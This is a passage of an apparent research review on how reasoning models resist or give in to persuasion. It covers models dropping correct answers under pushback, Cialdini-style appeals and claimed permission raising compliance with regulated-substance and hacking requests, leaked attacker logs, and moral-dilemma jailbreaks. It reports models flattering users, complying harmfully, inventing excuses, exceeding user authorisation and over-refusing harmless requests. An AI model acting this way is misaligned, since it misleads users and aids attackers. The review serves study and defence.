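where γ is between 0 and ½. With γ below ½, a single failure costs more than failures in all the later rounds put together. Eight of the nine models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the baseline. The standardised differences ranged from 0.12 to 0.40, which researchers usually consider small to moderate. Claude 4.5 was the exception.

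The table shows how many of each model's correct answers were challenged, how many of those it changed at least once, and its average accuracy over the eight rounds.

| Model | Correct answers challenged | Changed at least once | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 30 (5%) | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 33 (6%) | 98.9 |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 39 (7%) | 97.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 76 (13%) | 96.3 |
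| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 92 (14%) | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 103 (16%) | 96.5 |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 128 (20%) | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 260 (40%) | 89.9 |
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 347 (52%) | 86.3 |
| GPT-4o (baseline) | 547 | not reported | 91.3 |

The reasoning models differ from one another far more than a typical one differs from GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 4.5 had lower average accuracy than the baseline. Claude 4.5 started with more correct answers, some probably to harder questions, but it had only 43 more than GPT-OSS-120B and changed 317 more.

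These results can't show what reasoning contributed, because the only baseline, GPT-4o, differs from the reasoning models in other ways. It is older than most of them, and six of the nine come from other companies. Its initial accuracy was also lower, at 78% compared with 82% to 95%. Any of the reasoning models may have had training against sycophancy that GPT-4o lacked.

The comparison includes only one non-reasoning model, GPT-4o, so it can't show how much non-reasoning models vary. If they vary as widely as the nine reasoning models do, a different baseline could have reversed the result. The significance tests on individual models don't address this, because they show only that the reasoning models' advantage over GPT-4o probably isn't an accident of which questions the experimenters chose. However, GPT-4o was the most consistent model in the team's previous study, so it was not an easy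 baseline to beat.

It is also unclear how much the nine models reasoned before answering. Li and colleagues report using default sampling settings but don't list any thinking settings, and some models, such as Qwen3, can run with thinking off.

### Expertise and suggested answers

Appeals to expertise were the least effective form of pushback overall, while suggesting a specific wrong answer produced the highest or second-highest rate of changed answers in every model. Li and colleagues propose that models treat explicit claims to expertise as suspect. But their "expert" only said that the answer was inaccurate, so a model that accepted this would still have to choose among the three remaining options, whereas the suggestion supplied a specific answer.

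The failure counts also make the suggested answer look less exceptional. Li and colleagues attribute 155 failures to the suggested answer and 338 to the two messages that only questioned or rejected the model's answer, an average of 169 each.

Appeals to authority worked better when they came with a specific answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested five reasoning models on questions about images, using messages that each put forward a wrong answer. When the message arrived together with the question, a bare statement of the wrong answer succeeded 57.9% of the time on average, a claim of authority 45.1% and a claim of social consensus 39.8%. Authority was more effective than most other cues. For harmful requests, *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found authority endorsement among the more effective techniques, so the weak effect of expertise in Li and colleagues'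 experiment is a poor guide to jailbreaks.

Islam and colleagues also tested whether social pressure changes the reasoning or only the final answer. They took mathematics questions on which a model had given in to pressure, restored the chain of thought it had written without pressure, and let it answer again. It returned to the correct answer in 79.2% of cases. Pressure can therefore change the answer by changing the chain of thought, which limits how much protection having a chain of thought provides.

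### Evidence that reasoning doesn't help

In *Reasoning Models Are More Easily Gaslighted Than You Think*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) told three reasoning models that their correct answers to image-based questions were wrong. Averaged over three test sets, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 47.6% for o4-mini, from 67.8% to 41.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from 69.3% to 40.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models gave up between 35% and 42% of their correct answers.

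These are large losses, but the experiment included no non-reasoning models, so the title's comparison is with what readers might expect. Accuracy could only fall, because the researchers challenged only correct answers. A model that first guessed correctly might have failed on a second attempt without any pressure. Asking the question again neutrally would have shown how often that happened.

*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) directly compares reasoning models with other models. The reasoning models started with a weaker tendency to judge statements as true (truth bias), at 49.7% compared with 69.8% for the others. Under pressure, this bias rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 11.3 points in the reasoning models and 11.0 in the others. The reasoning models gave in 17.3% of the time and the others 21.5%, a difference that could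 easily be chance. The most closely matched pair in the study is DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, and V3, which share a base model. False pressure cut R1's accuracy by 6.0 points and V3's by 7.0.

### When the model can check the answer

The difficulty of checking an answer helps explain these conflicting results. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models 200 questions with reasoning disabled, then pushed for a particular answer over three more turns. They measured how often a model that had not endorsed this answer at the start did so by the end.

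A computer program found the smallest number of clues needed to rule out the user's wrong answer to each logic puzzle. Models adopted the wrong answer in 6.4% of conversations when one clue was enough, and in 48.0% when 12 or 16 were needed. Much of this difference came from whether the models could solve the puzzle. On the harder puzzles, they gave in 3.5% of the time when they could reliably solve them and 35.5% of the time when they mostly could not. Much of the apparent sycophancy in such tests is a model following a confident user on a problem it can't solve.

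Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, then repeated the test at maximum reasoning effort. On the harder puzzles, the rates at which they adopted wrong answers fell to zero, from 19.2% and 12.5% respectively. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of space on some of the largest problems. Counting only the conversations it completed in both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 points. Across all the puzzles and equations, neither model adopted a wrong answer in nearly 1,200 conversations at maximum effort.

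The models resisted pressure because reasoning let them solve the problems. Before any pressure, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 24.4% of the harder puzzles with reasoning off and 98.1% with reasoning at maximum. Reasoning had an inconsistent effect on personal choices, where there is no answer to work out. Claude Sonnet 5 endorsed the user's preferred choice 44.2% of the time without reasoning and 25.2% with it, while GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 90% of the time in both settings.

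Fallacious arguments should provide the clearest test of whether deliberation helps, but even with reasoning off, they worked no better than plain repetition. Repetition succeeded in 15.0% of conversations and fallacies in 12.9%. When the same models and questions were compared, adding a fallacy lowered the success rate by 3.6 points. These fallacies were short and scripted, and a more carefully constructed argument might do better.

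### From answers to refusals

The questions on contested policies are the part of Yang and colleagues' experiment most relevant to jailbreaks. These questions have no correct answer for a model to compute, but models are trained not to take sides on them. With reasoning off, Grok 4.3 endorsed the user's position in 0.4% of conversations and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 51.4%. Yet all eight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, almost never gave up an established fact, so a model that holds firm on facts can still be easy to talk out of a trained rule.

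Endorsing a political position is very different from giving harmful help. Tan and colleagues come closer to measuring persuasion toward both wrong answers and harmful help. They put nine models through the same three rounds of persuasion on knowledge questions and on safety questions. On average, the models abandoned 79.3% of their correct knowledge answers and 52.2% of their correct safety answers. GPT-4o abandoned 51.1% of its correct knowledge answers and 12.5% of its correct safety answers, while Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 96.7% and 94.2%.

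Models that were easier to persuade on knowledge also tended to be easier to persuade on safety. The rank correlation between the two sets of rates is 0.87, where 1 would mean an identical order. Gemma-2-9B is the main exception, ranking sixth of nine for resistance on knowledge and third on safety. This is decent evidence for a shared tendency to give in, although differences in general ability could produce the same pattern.

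The gap between the two averages is harder to interpret. The models initially answered only 39% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 70% of the safety questions, so more of their correct knowledge answers were probably guesses. GPT-4o's firmness on safety also looks more like rigidity than careful weighing of reasons, because when its original answer was wrong, it accepted a correction on 85.3% of knowledge questions but only 26.3% of safety questions.

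Even the safety questions measured belief persuasion, because the models had to choose the safe option from a list. A model could identify that option and still write something harmful when a user asked for it, or miss the option and still refuse the request. None of the nine models was a reasoning model, so the correlation can't show whether deliberation strengthens both kinds of resistance.

The finding that deliberation helps models keep correct answers is therefore good evidence about only some persuasion jailbreaks, mainly those that rest on a flawed argument. None of these experiments tested the link directly by measuring how often the same models abandon correct answers and how often they comply with harmful requests, with thinking on and off and matched controls for each.

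## Authority, commitment and other social cues

Two studies from a group at the Wharton business school measured how often flattery or a famous name gets a model to do something harmful, which tests on factual questions can't show. Both paired every persuasive prompt with a matched control. The 2025 study tested a model with no trained reasoning, and the 2026 study tested three reasoning models.

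### Cialdini's seven principles

The two studies use the seven principles Robert Cialdini proposed to explain why people agree to requests, and he co-authored both studies. The table's last column covers whether each principle could also give a model a real reason to help.

| Principle | People tend to comply when | Can it carry a real reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | an expert or official makes or supports the request | Yes, if the authority is relevant and probably genuine |
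| Commitment | they have already agreed to something similar | Rarely, because earlier help doesn't make later help safer |
| Liking | the person asking is friendly, similar to them or full of praise | No |
| Reciprocity | the person asking has done them a favour | No |
| Scarcity | time or supply is running out | Sometimes, because a real emergency makes refusing more costly |
| Social proof | many others do the same thing | Sometimes, because common practice is weak evidence that something is acceptable |
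| Unity | they share an identity with the person asking, such as family | Rarely, unless the relationship gives that person a right to the help |

*Persuasion Index* (2026), a framework for analysing persuasive text, similarly places reciprocity and scarcity among the appeals that work mainly by the peripheral route, that is, without close scrutiny.

Authority is harder to classify because it can combine several claims. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) separates three questions: who is asking, what evidence supports their statements, and whether they have permission for the action. Proof of identity answers only the first question, since even a famous engineer may have no right to test a company's network.

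The experiment in *The Follow-Up Effect* (2026) makes a related distinction. Models approve or deny business requests, such as insurance claims, and each request they should clearly deny lacks one requirement. Some messages assert, without proof, a fact that would satisfy that requirement. Others apply pressure, appeal to emotion or say that a supervisor has approved the request. Only the factual claim addresses the reason for denial, so it could persuade a model that correctly ignores the other messages.

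### Three reasoning models

In the 2026 study, Meincke and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning enabled. Every harmful request asked for help with a regulated substance. The team took substances from US federal lists of controlled drugs and chemicals, grouped them by pharmacological category, and piloted every candidate. They drew one substance from each of six categories, using only those that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. The results therefore concern borderline requests and may not apply to requests that models almost never grant.

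Three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions of each prompt make 252 combinations. The team ran 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in total.

A language model graded each answer as "no compliance" (a refusal), "partial compliance" (some relevant information, with key details held back) or "full compliance" (a substantive answer that included those details). The headline rates appear to count both partial and full compliance.

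Two people independently rated a sample of the answers, and their ratings correlated with the judge's at about 0.73. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the sample contained 70 conversations. With a sample that small, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 0.8. The correlation also doesn't show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient overall. But a constant bias would affect both versions of a prompt, so it should distort the persuasion lift less than it distorts the rates themselves.

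Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% with the matched controls to 51.3% with the persuasive prompts, a lift of 16 percentage points.

| Principle | Matched control (%) | Persuasive prompt (%) | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 25 | 35 | 10 |
| Commitment | 47 | 83 | 36 |
| Liking | 19 | 26 | 7 |
| Reciprocity | 24 | 31 | 7 |
| Scarcity | 54 | 63 | 9 |
| Social proof | 57 | 76 | 19 |
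| Unity | 23 | 45 | 22 |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. This is strong evidence that social cues still affect these models when reasoning is enabled. Commitment accounted for about a third of the total increase, and the other six principles raised compliance by about 12 points on average.

Individual cases also differ widely, which the averages don't show. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that a unity prompt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66% for one substance.

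### How well the controls matched

Compliance with the controls ranged from 19% for liking to 57% for social proof, even though the models and substances were the same. Differences in wording that were not intended to persuade therefore changed compliance by up to 38 points, more than any of the seven principles did. Without separate controls, much of this variation would have looked like an effect of persuasion.

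Some control prompts may themselves have been persuasive. The social-proof control, for instance, described the topic as common in university teaching, which could make the request seem ordinary. The 19-point increase measures only the additional effect of saying that many students do the same thing.

The authority pair used a short imagined scene to compare a request from a famous scientist with the same request from a stranger. Fame has no bearing on whether a request should be allowed, so the pair tested the effect of a social cue. The 10-point increase is therefore a poor guide to how the models would respond to a user who claims a relevant job.

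The commitment pair was less well matched. In the persuasive version, the model first helped with a milder request of the same kind. In the control, the user made the main request straight away. The persuasive conversation was therefore longer, and the model's earlier help might have led it to continue in the same way even if it had no tendency to honour commitments.

Boots tested commitment under more closely matched conditions, using Qwen3-4B. In two fictional briefing tasks, another AI agent pressed the model to go beyond what its user had authorised. The two versions being compared included the same earlier agreement to cooperate and the same later request, but only one cited the agreement as a reason to comply. Citing it raised the rate at which the model attempted an unauthorised action from 43.3% to 96.7%. Appealing to an earlier agreement can therefore have a large effect beyond that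 of the agreement itself. But the study tested only one small model, and exceeding a user's permission is a different failure from helping with a regulated substance.

Meincke and colleagues wrote one pair of wordings for each principle. Hundreds of repetitions show precisely how a model responds to that pair, but not how it would respond to another version of the same appeal. For this reason, the team warns against using the results to rank the principles.

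### Comparing the two studies

The earlier study, *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), tested GPT-4o mini, a small model without trained reasoning. In 28,000 conversations, the user asked the model either to insult them or to help with a regulated substance. GPT-4o mini complied with 33.3% of the matched control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive prompts, an increase of about 39 percentage points.

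An odds ratio gives another way to compare the two results. The odds of compliance are the number of compliant answers for each non-compliant one, or p / (1 − p) when the compliance rate is p. The odds ratio divides the odds with persuasion by the odds without it:

- **2026, reasoning models:** (0.513 / 0.487) ÷ (0.353 / 0.647) ≈ 1.9
- **2025, GPT-4o mini:** (0.720 / 0.280) ÷ (0.333 / 0.667) ≈ 5.2

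Persuasion thus multiplied the odds of compliance by about 1.9 in the newer models and 5.2 in GPT-4o mini. Knowledge at Wharton reports that persuasion "more than" doubled the odds in the 2026 study. The discrepancy may arise because an odds ratio adjusted for differences between models and substances is usually somewhat higher than one calculated from pooled percentages.

The 2025 paper also reports two less familiar experiments. One tested five more requests on GPT-4o mini. The other was a pilot that used the same prompts on GPT-4o, a larger model that was also not trained to reason.

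| Test | Control (%) | Persuasive (%) | Lift (points) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, two main requests | 33.3 | 72.0 | 38.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, five further requests | 22.2 | 50.6 | 28.4 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4o, pilot | 23.2 | 33.6 | 10.4 | 1.7 |
| Three reasoning models, 2026 | 35.3 | 51.3 | 16.0 | 1.9 |

### Are reasoning models more resistant?

Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are "more resistant, but not truly or consistently resistant". Their data show that the models are not truly or consistently resistant, but the claim that they are more resistant depends on a comparison with the 2025 study, because the 2026 study tested only reasoning models and never turned reasoning off.

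GPT-4o mini differs from the three newer models in age and safety training as well as reasoning, and two of the three come from other companies. The requests also changed, and Meincke and colleagues suggest that the earlier lift was larger partly because an insult is an easier request. But removing the insults would barely change the gap between the studies, because GPT-4o mini's lift was almost the same for both kinds of request. Compliance rose from 28.1% to 67.4% for insults and from 38.5% to 76.5% for the regulated substance.

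The choice of substances could matter more. Adding the five further requests lowered GPT-4o mini's odds ratio from 5.2 to 3.6, though the model was the same. The 2026 team also chose substances by a different method, and its requests may have been more serious.

The persuasive prompts also changed between 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 authority prompt, the user said a well-known AI developer had assured them that the model would help. In the control, the assurance came from someone with no knowledge of AI. An AI developer might know what a model is allowed to do, so the assurance gives the model some reason to help. The 2025 prompt produced a lift of 66 points, compared with 10 for the 2026 prompt, which cited a famous scientist.

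The effects of other principles changed unevenly. The lift from scarcity fell from 51 points to 9, while the lifts from liking and reciprocity fell by only a few points each. The lift from social proof rose from 11 points to 19. If reasoning made models generally resistant to social cues, we would expect a more even decline, although some cues could be easier to detect than others.

The change in scoring is another confounder. In 2025, GPT-4o mini judged its own answers as either compliant or not. The newer models hedged more often, so the team introduced the three-level scale. A judge limited to two labels could have classified many of these partial answers differently.

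The GPT-4o pilot is the strongest evidence against the idea that reasoning caused the smaller effect. GPT-4o, which is not trained to reason, had an odds ratio of about 1.7, slightly lower than that of the three reasoning models. Persuasion raised its compliance with requests about regulated substances by only 1.7 points.

These figures leave out 22 of the 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12 of them, GPT-4o always complied with the control version, so compliance couldn't rise. In the other 10, it never complied with either version. Including all 22 would have made the average lift even smaller.

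In the remaining combinations, GPT-4o complied with about 67% of the controls about regulated substances. Its low lift therefore reflects a high starting point as well as any resistance to persuasion, and doesn't make it safer. The pilot used the 2025 prompts, so its odds ratio isn't directly comparable with the 2026 result. But it shows that changing the model, with no reasoning involved, can reduce the measured effect of persuasion by as much as the difference between the two studies.

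The data therefore neither establish nor count against the idea that reasoning made the newer models more resistant. Running the same prompts on the same three models with thinking turned off would be a much better test. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, applied the same principles to six open models, including the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. However, they counted a success if any of seven persuasive versions worked and compared this with a single plain request.

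### When a model notices the tactic

In their chains of thought, the reasoning models sometimes identified a persuasion attempt. In a conversation that used liking as a persuasion technique, one model wrote, "The user is trying to butter me up." Such recognition would be expected if reasoning makes models more resistant to persuasion.

Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro told Dolan that "compliance rates plummet" when models detect a tactic, so the researchers made the prompts subtler. For scarcity, they placed the time pressure among routine details so that the models would be less likely to detect it.

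These observations from testing don't prove that recognizing manipulation caused the refusals. Clumsy wording or a more alarming request could make a model more likely both to mention manipulation and to refuse. A model might also be heading towards a refusal already and mention the flattery as a justification. Experimenters could test this by deleting the mention of manipulation from the chain of thought, letting the model continue, and checking whether it still refuses.

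If recognition does protect models, the 16-point lift measures susceptibility to fairly subtle persuasion, because the researchers' revisions had removed some of the attempts that deliberation was best able to catch. More obvious versions might have had little effect or even reduced compliance. But attackers can also revise their prompts, so the subtle versions may be a better guide to the risk from a patient attacker.

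The liking prompts still raised compliance by 7 points on average. Either the models seldom detected the flattery, or they often did not refuse even when they detected it.

### Does susceptibility lie below the reasoning?

Meincke and colleagues infer that the susceptibility lies "below the surface of explicit reasoning". They suggest that models learn from human text that people defer to experts, return favours and help their relatives. Training on human feedback then reinforces this, because raters prefer polite and cooperative answers.

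This explanation for the sensitivity is plausible, and it would account for why models from three companies with different safety methods all responded to the same cues. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that models are more likely to comply when told that a survey of people favoured complying, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. A model that learned its social behaviour from human writing might well respond this way.

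That contrast doesn't hold for every model. The 2025 social-proof prompts described how often other language models had complied with similar requests. Giving a high figure instead of a low one raised GPT-4o mini's compliance by 11 points on average and by 16.5 points for the regulated substance.

The inference about explicit reasoning is also weaker than the account of training. Persuasion could still work on a model that deliberates, either by bypassing the chain of thought or by influencing it. For instance, a model told that a relative is asking could write in its chain of thought that the request is probably harmless, and help on that basis. Islam and colleagues' test with restored chains of thought suggests that social pressure can work through the chain of thought on mathematics questions.

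Compliance reportedly falls sharply once a model identifies a tactic. This also fits poorly with the idea that the effect occurs entirely outside explicit reasoning, because in that case what the model writes about the tactic should make little difference.

A similar experiment could show whether the cue acts through the model's written reasoning when the request is harmful. Researchers would have the model write a chain of thought for the matched control, insert that reasoning after the persuasive prompt, and let the model answer. If the persuasion lift disappeared, the cue would be acting by changing what the model writes. If the full lift remained, the cue would be acting outside the written reasoning. A partial drop would mean that both processes contribute.

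### Orders and claims of permission

Other controlled tests suggest that the effect of authority depends greatly on its form. In *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026), 20 models chose between safe and unsafe actions in clinical cases. They chose an unsafe action 14.3% of the time without added pressure. An explicit order from a superior raised this to 16.0%, an odds ratio of only about 1.1, and the other five kinds of pressure had smaller effects.

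A short reminder to verify or escalate unsafe instructions had a much larger effect, lowering the rate under authority to 9.6%. The small effect of authority is similar to the weak effect of expert appeals on factual answers. But the models chose from four options, two of them clearly safe, which may make an unsafe order easier to resist than in an open conversation.

A claim of permission can have a greater effect. In *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026), harmful requests came with a note saying that a supervisor had reported the action as authorised. The table gives the average probability that Qwen2.5-32B, one of nine models tested, would approve the request.

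| Note attached to the harmful request | Probability of approval (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.2 |
| Authorisation claim, labelled unverified | 12.9 |
| Authorisation claim without the label | 26.7 |
| Authorisation that someone had explicitly checked | 34.5 |

The unlabelled claim more than doubled the probability of approval, while the same claim with a warning label had almost no effect. Qwen2.5-32B could evidently discount an unverified claim when the prompt identified it as one, but it often failed to do so without that label. A chain of thought might correct this, because it could include a step that considers whether the claim has been verified. Qwen2.5-32B has no trained reasoning, so the result can't show whether deliberation would help in practice.

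### Permission claims in attackers' logs

Real attackers regularly make such claims. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published *Keep going bro, you've got this*, a study of AI prompt logs that hackers had accidentally exposed online. The hackers mostly used closed commercial models, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

Talos found that in most cases the user claimed to have permission and the model complied. It found no sophisticated encodings. Many users said they owned the equipment they wanted to attack. Others described the work as a security competition or as part of a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws in its systems. One operator saved a blanket authorisation in the assistant's memory so that it would apply to later sessions.

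The clearest example of a single claim changing a model's assessment involves the operator of a bulk email business. The model had objected that the recipients had never signed up for the service and that the messages misleadingly implied they had. When the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of the service, the model accepted this without evidence and withdrew its objection. It also invented an innocent explanation for file names that pointed to other companies' customers.

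The claim would have been a good reason if true, so this was deception about a fact. But the model could have noticed that the claim conflicted with information it already had. More careful deliberation might have prevented the error, though here the model's additional reasoning helped to excuse it.

Models also resisted in some of the logs. One refused to test a company's systems until the user provided a link to a bug bounty programme or a written description of the permitted work. Users sometimes overcame such objections just by repeating that the work was for a bug bounty. Another operator's assistant refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, but in other conversations it carried out active attacks after the user briefly claimed ownership.

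Some users were probably telling the truth. One user gave the model detailed rules from a real bug bounty programme and seemed to Talos to be a legitimate researcher.

In these logs of real use, plain claims of permission often precede harmful help, but Talos had no matched controls, so it's unclear how much the claims contributed. Some models might have helped without them. The sample also consists of users who carelessly exposed their logs, and the report doesn't compare models with thinking on and off.

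In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), every system rejected a user's bare claim to be its developer, possibly because very few users are a model's developer, while many own a server or a website, so a claim of ownership is far more likely to be true. Some systems later accepted the developer claim after giving the user a test they devised. Even then, accepting the false identity didn't necessarily lead them to grant extra permissions. Boots recommends separating identity from permission in this way.

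## Moral arguments and justifications the model supplies itself

A moral argument gives a model reasons to think complying is right, whereas a claim of permission gives it one fact to weigh. If deliberation makes models easier to persuade because they weigh the reasons users give, the effect should be clearest with moral arguments.

### The lesser-evil argument

Most of these arguments have the same general form:

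1. Somebody will suffer a serious harm unless the model helps.
2. The model's help would prevent that harm, and nothing else would.
3. The help would itself do less harm.
4. When every option does harm, one should choose the option that does least.
5. So the model should help.

If a moral argument for helping is valid, a careful reasoner has to reject at least one premise to reject its conclusion. Suppose a user asks for help breaking into a company's network and says that a fault in its systems will otherwise injure people tonight. The model can't check whether the fault exists, but it can work out that breaking in isn't the only option, because the user could call the company or the emergency services.

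The user might answer that even a small chance of preventing injuries is worth taking. Let p be the probability that the story is true, B the net harm that helping would prevent if it is true, and C the harm that helping would do if it is false. Helping is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If one such story in a thousand is true, B must be more than 999 times as large as C. But the user can make B as large as they like by telling a more dramatic story. A model that keeps p fixed while the stakes grow will eventually give in, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. The model should instead lower p as the story becomes more extreme.

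Some moral arguments also go directly from what a person in a dilemma should do to what the model should write. Even if the person would be right to act, the user may not be in that position, and discussing the dilemma rarely requires usable instructions. Deliberation should help a model detect this mistake, as with other fallacies.

Developers also set some rules that no argument is meant to override. Fortune (2026) reports that the constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude contains hard constraints, such as never giving meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks. OpenAI ranks hard safety boundaries above users' requests in its framework for model behaviour, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A model that follows such a rule can refuse even when it fails to find the flaw in an argument.

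Many newer models give ethical reasons when they refuse, which users can then argue against. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons 92% of the time, while 92% of GPT-4o's refusals gave no reason at all. But a stated reason may not be the real cause of a refusal. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 models on moral dilemmas and found that some models' justifications didn't match the actions they chose.

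### Harmful requests inside ethical dilemmas

In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Chua, Thai and colleagues (2025) measured how often models gave harmful help when the request was part of an ethical dilemma. They used 100 harmful requests and wrote dilemmas based on four moral theories. Utilitarianism judges actions by their overall consequences, deontology by duties, virtue ethics by character, and care ethics by responsibilities to particular people. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

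| Moral theory | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 70 | 76 | 46 |
| Care ethics | 63 | 79 | 61 |
| Virtue ethics | 61 | 79 | 54 |
| Deontology | 58 | 78 | 53 |

Averaged over the three models, the rates for the four theories lie between 63% and 68%. With only 100 requests, differences this small could easily be chance. The lesser-evil argument is utilitarian, but dilemmas about duty worked about as well. *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, 2026) likewise reports that moral reframing raised compliance in five models.

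The results vary much more between models. Utilitarian dilemmas succeeded on 87% of requests to GLM-4-Plus but only 14% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

It is unclear how much of this success comes from the moral argument. Each conversation could last up to six rounds, and a harmful answer in any round counted as a success. A single message containing a logical appeal succeeded on 1% of the same requests to GPT-4o and none of those to DeepSeek-V3. But another multi-turn method, which used no ethical dilemma, succeeded on 39% for GPT-4o and 50% for DeepSeek-V3. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet it reached 37%, compared with 14% for the dilemmas. The longer conversation probably explains a good part of the effect. The study has no control that keeps the same conversation and story but removes the moral reason for helping.

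Chua and colleagues also trained simple classifiers for two of the smaller models to detect, at each layer, whether the model represented a prompt as harmful. In Mistral-7B, the classifiers flagged nearly all the dilemma prompts in the early layers. By layer 15 they flagged almost none, whether or not the request inside was harmful, though they still flagged about 90% of plain harmful requests.

They conclude that ethical reasoning suppresses an early recognition of harm. But the early layers could equally have been responding to alarming wording, while the later layers failed to distinguish harmful dilemmas from harmless ones. If so, the model overlooked the harm rather than being persuaded to accept it.

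### Dilemmas and reasoning models

The appendix reports results for three reasoning models on 100 requests from StrongREJECT. The table also includes the two small models without trained reasoning, which were tested on the same set.

| Model | Plain request (%) | Logical appeal (%) | Ethical dilemma (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 6 | 6 | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3 | 23 | 46 |
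| Llama-3.1-8B | not reported | 20 | 66 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 41 | 44 |

The dilemmas worked on all three reasoning models, though only rarely on Kimi-K2-Thinking. Two of the three gave in less often than either small model, the opposite of what follows from the susceptibility argument. However, the reasoning models are also much larger and had different safety training. The general settings limited answers to 1,024 tokens, and if this limit included the chain of thought, it may have cut off some reasoning before the model could answer.

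DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but R1's 32% and V3's 76% aren't directly comparable because they come from different sets of requests and different judges.

A better test of deliberation is to ask the same model to reason step by step. This raised the success rate of the dilemmas from 66% to 73% on Llama-3.1-8B and lowered it from 44% to 36% on Mistral-7B. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. Neither model was trained to reason, so the test provides little evidence about models that were.

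### Are reasoning models more utilitarian?

Reasoning models could be especially open to lesser-evil arguments if deliberation makes them more utilitarian. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini gave utilitarian answers more often than the non-reasoning model GPT-4o on two classic thought experiments. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people to one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a person into the trolley's path. The reasoning model endorsed pulling the lever in 99.2% of runs and pushing the person in 40.1%, compared with 41.5% and 0% for GPT-4o.

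Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the experiment with two reasoning models, o3 and o3-mini, and two non-reasoning models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. He also varied the wording of the prompt. On the trolley problem, the gap came mostly from GPT-4o declining to answer or not taking a position. With the original prompt, it endorsed pulling the lever in only 14% of runs and gave no clear answer in 69%. When the prompt described the scenario instead of just naming it, GPT-4o endorsed pulling the lever every time. When the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible, instead of "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o endorsed it in 99% of runs. The other three models gave the utilitarian answer at least 94% of the time on both versions.

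Part of the footbridge gap remained. The table shows the percentage of times each model endorsed pushing the person and, in brackets, refused to answer.

| Model | Original prompt | Scenario described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 (2) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 (0) | 0 (0) | 92 (0) |
| o3-mini | 2 (86) | 71 (0) | 53 (0) |
| o3 | 5 (55) | 43 (30) | 9 (3) |

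The described version supports the original claim, since only the reasoning models endorsed pushing. But the most utilitarian result in the table comes from a non-reasoning model, and o3's rate fell from 43% to 9% when the question changed. GPT-4o mini's answers are hard to interpret because, on the trolley problem, it answered "yes" 91% of the time even when "yes" meant leaving the lever alone.

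The share of utilitarian answers GPT-4o gave to an identical trolley prompt also fell from 30% to 14% within nine days. Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed the systems around the model, because the model version was the same.

The evidence that reasoning models are more utilitarian comes from only some wordings of one dilemma. Even a firm result would be weak evidence about jailbreaks. On the original footbridge prompt, the reasoning models refused far more often than the others, and GPT-4o never endorsed pushing but still gave harmful help in 46% of the utilitarian dilemmas.

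### Teaching a model to discuss the dilemma

Chua and colleagues also developed a defence called ethical reasoning robustness (ERR). It trains a model to analyse the ethics of a harmful dilemma without giving usable help, and to help normally with harmless requests. The training examples include written reasoning as well as answers. A small classifier estimates from the model's internal state whether a request is harmful, and the new training affects the answer more when this signal is stronger.

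The table compares versions of Llama-3.1-8B. XSTest, PHTest and FalseReject contain harmless requests that look harmful, so lower refusal rates are better. RATIONAL is an earlier method that trains a model to write a safety rationale before answering. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Dilemma success | XSTest refusals | PHTest refusals | FalseReject refusals | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
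| Original | 66 | 7 | 3 | 42 | 61 |
| RATIONAL | 3 | 25 | 77 | 88 | 41 |
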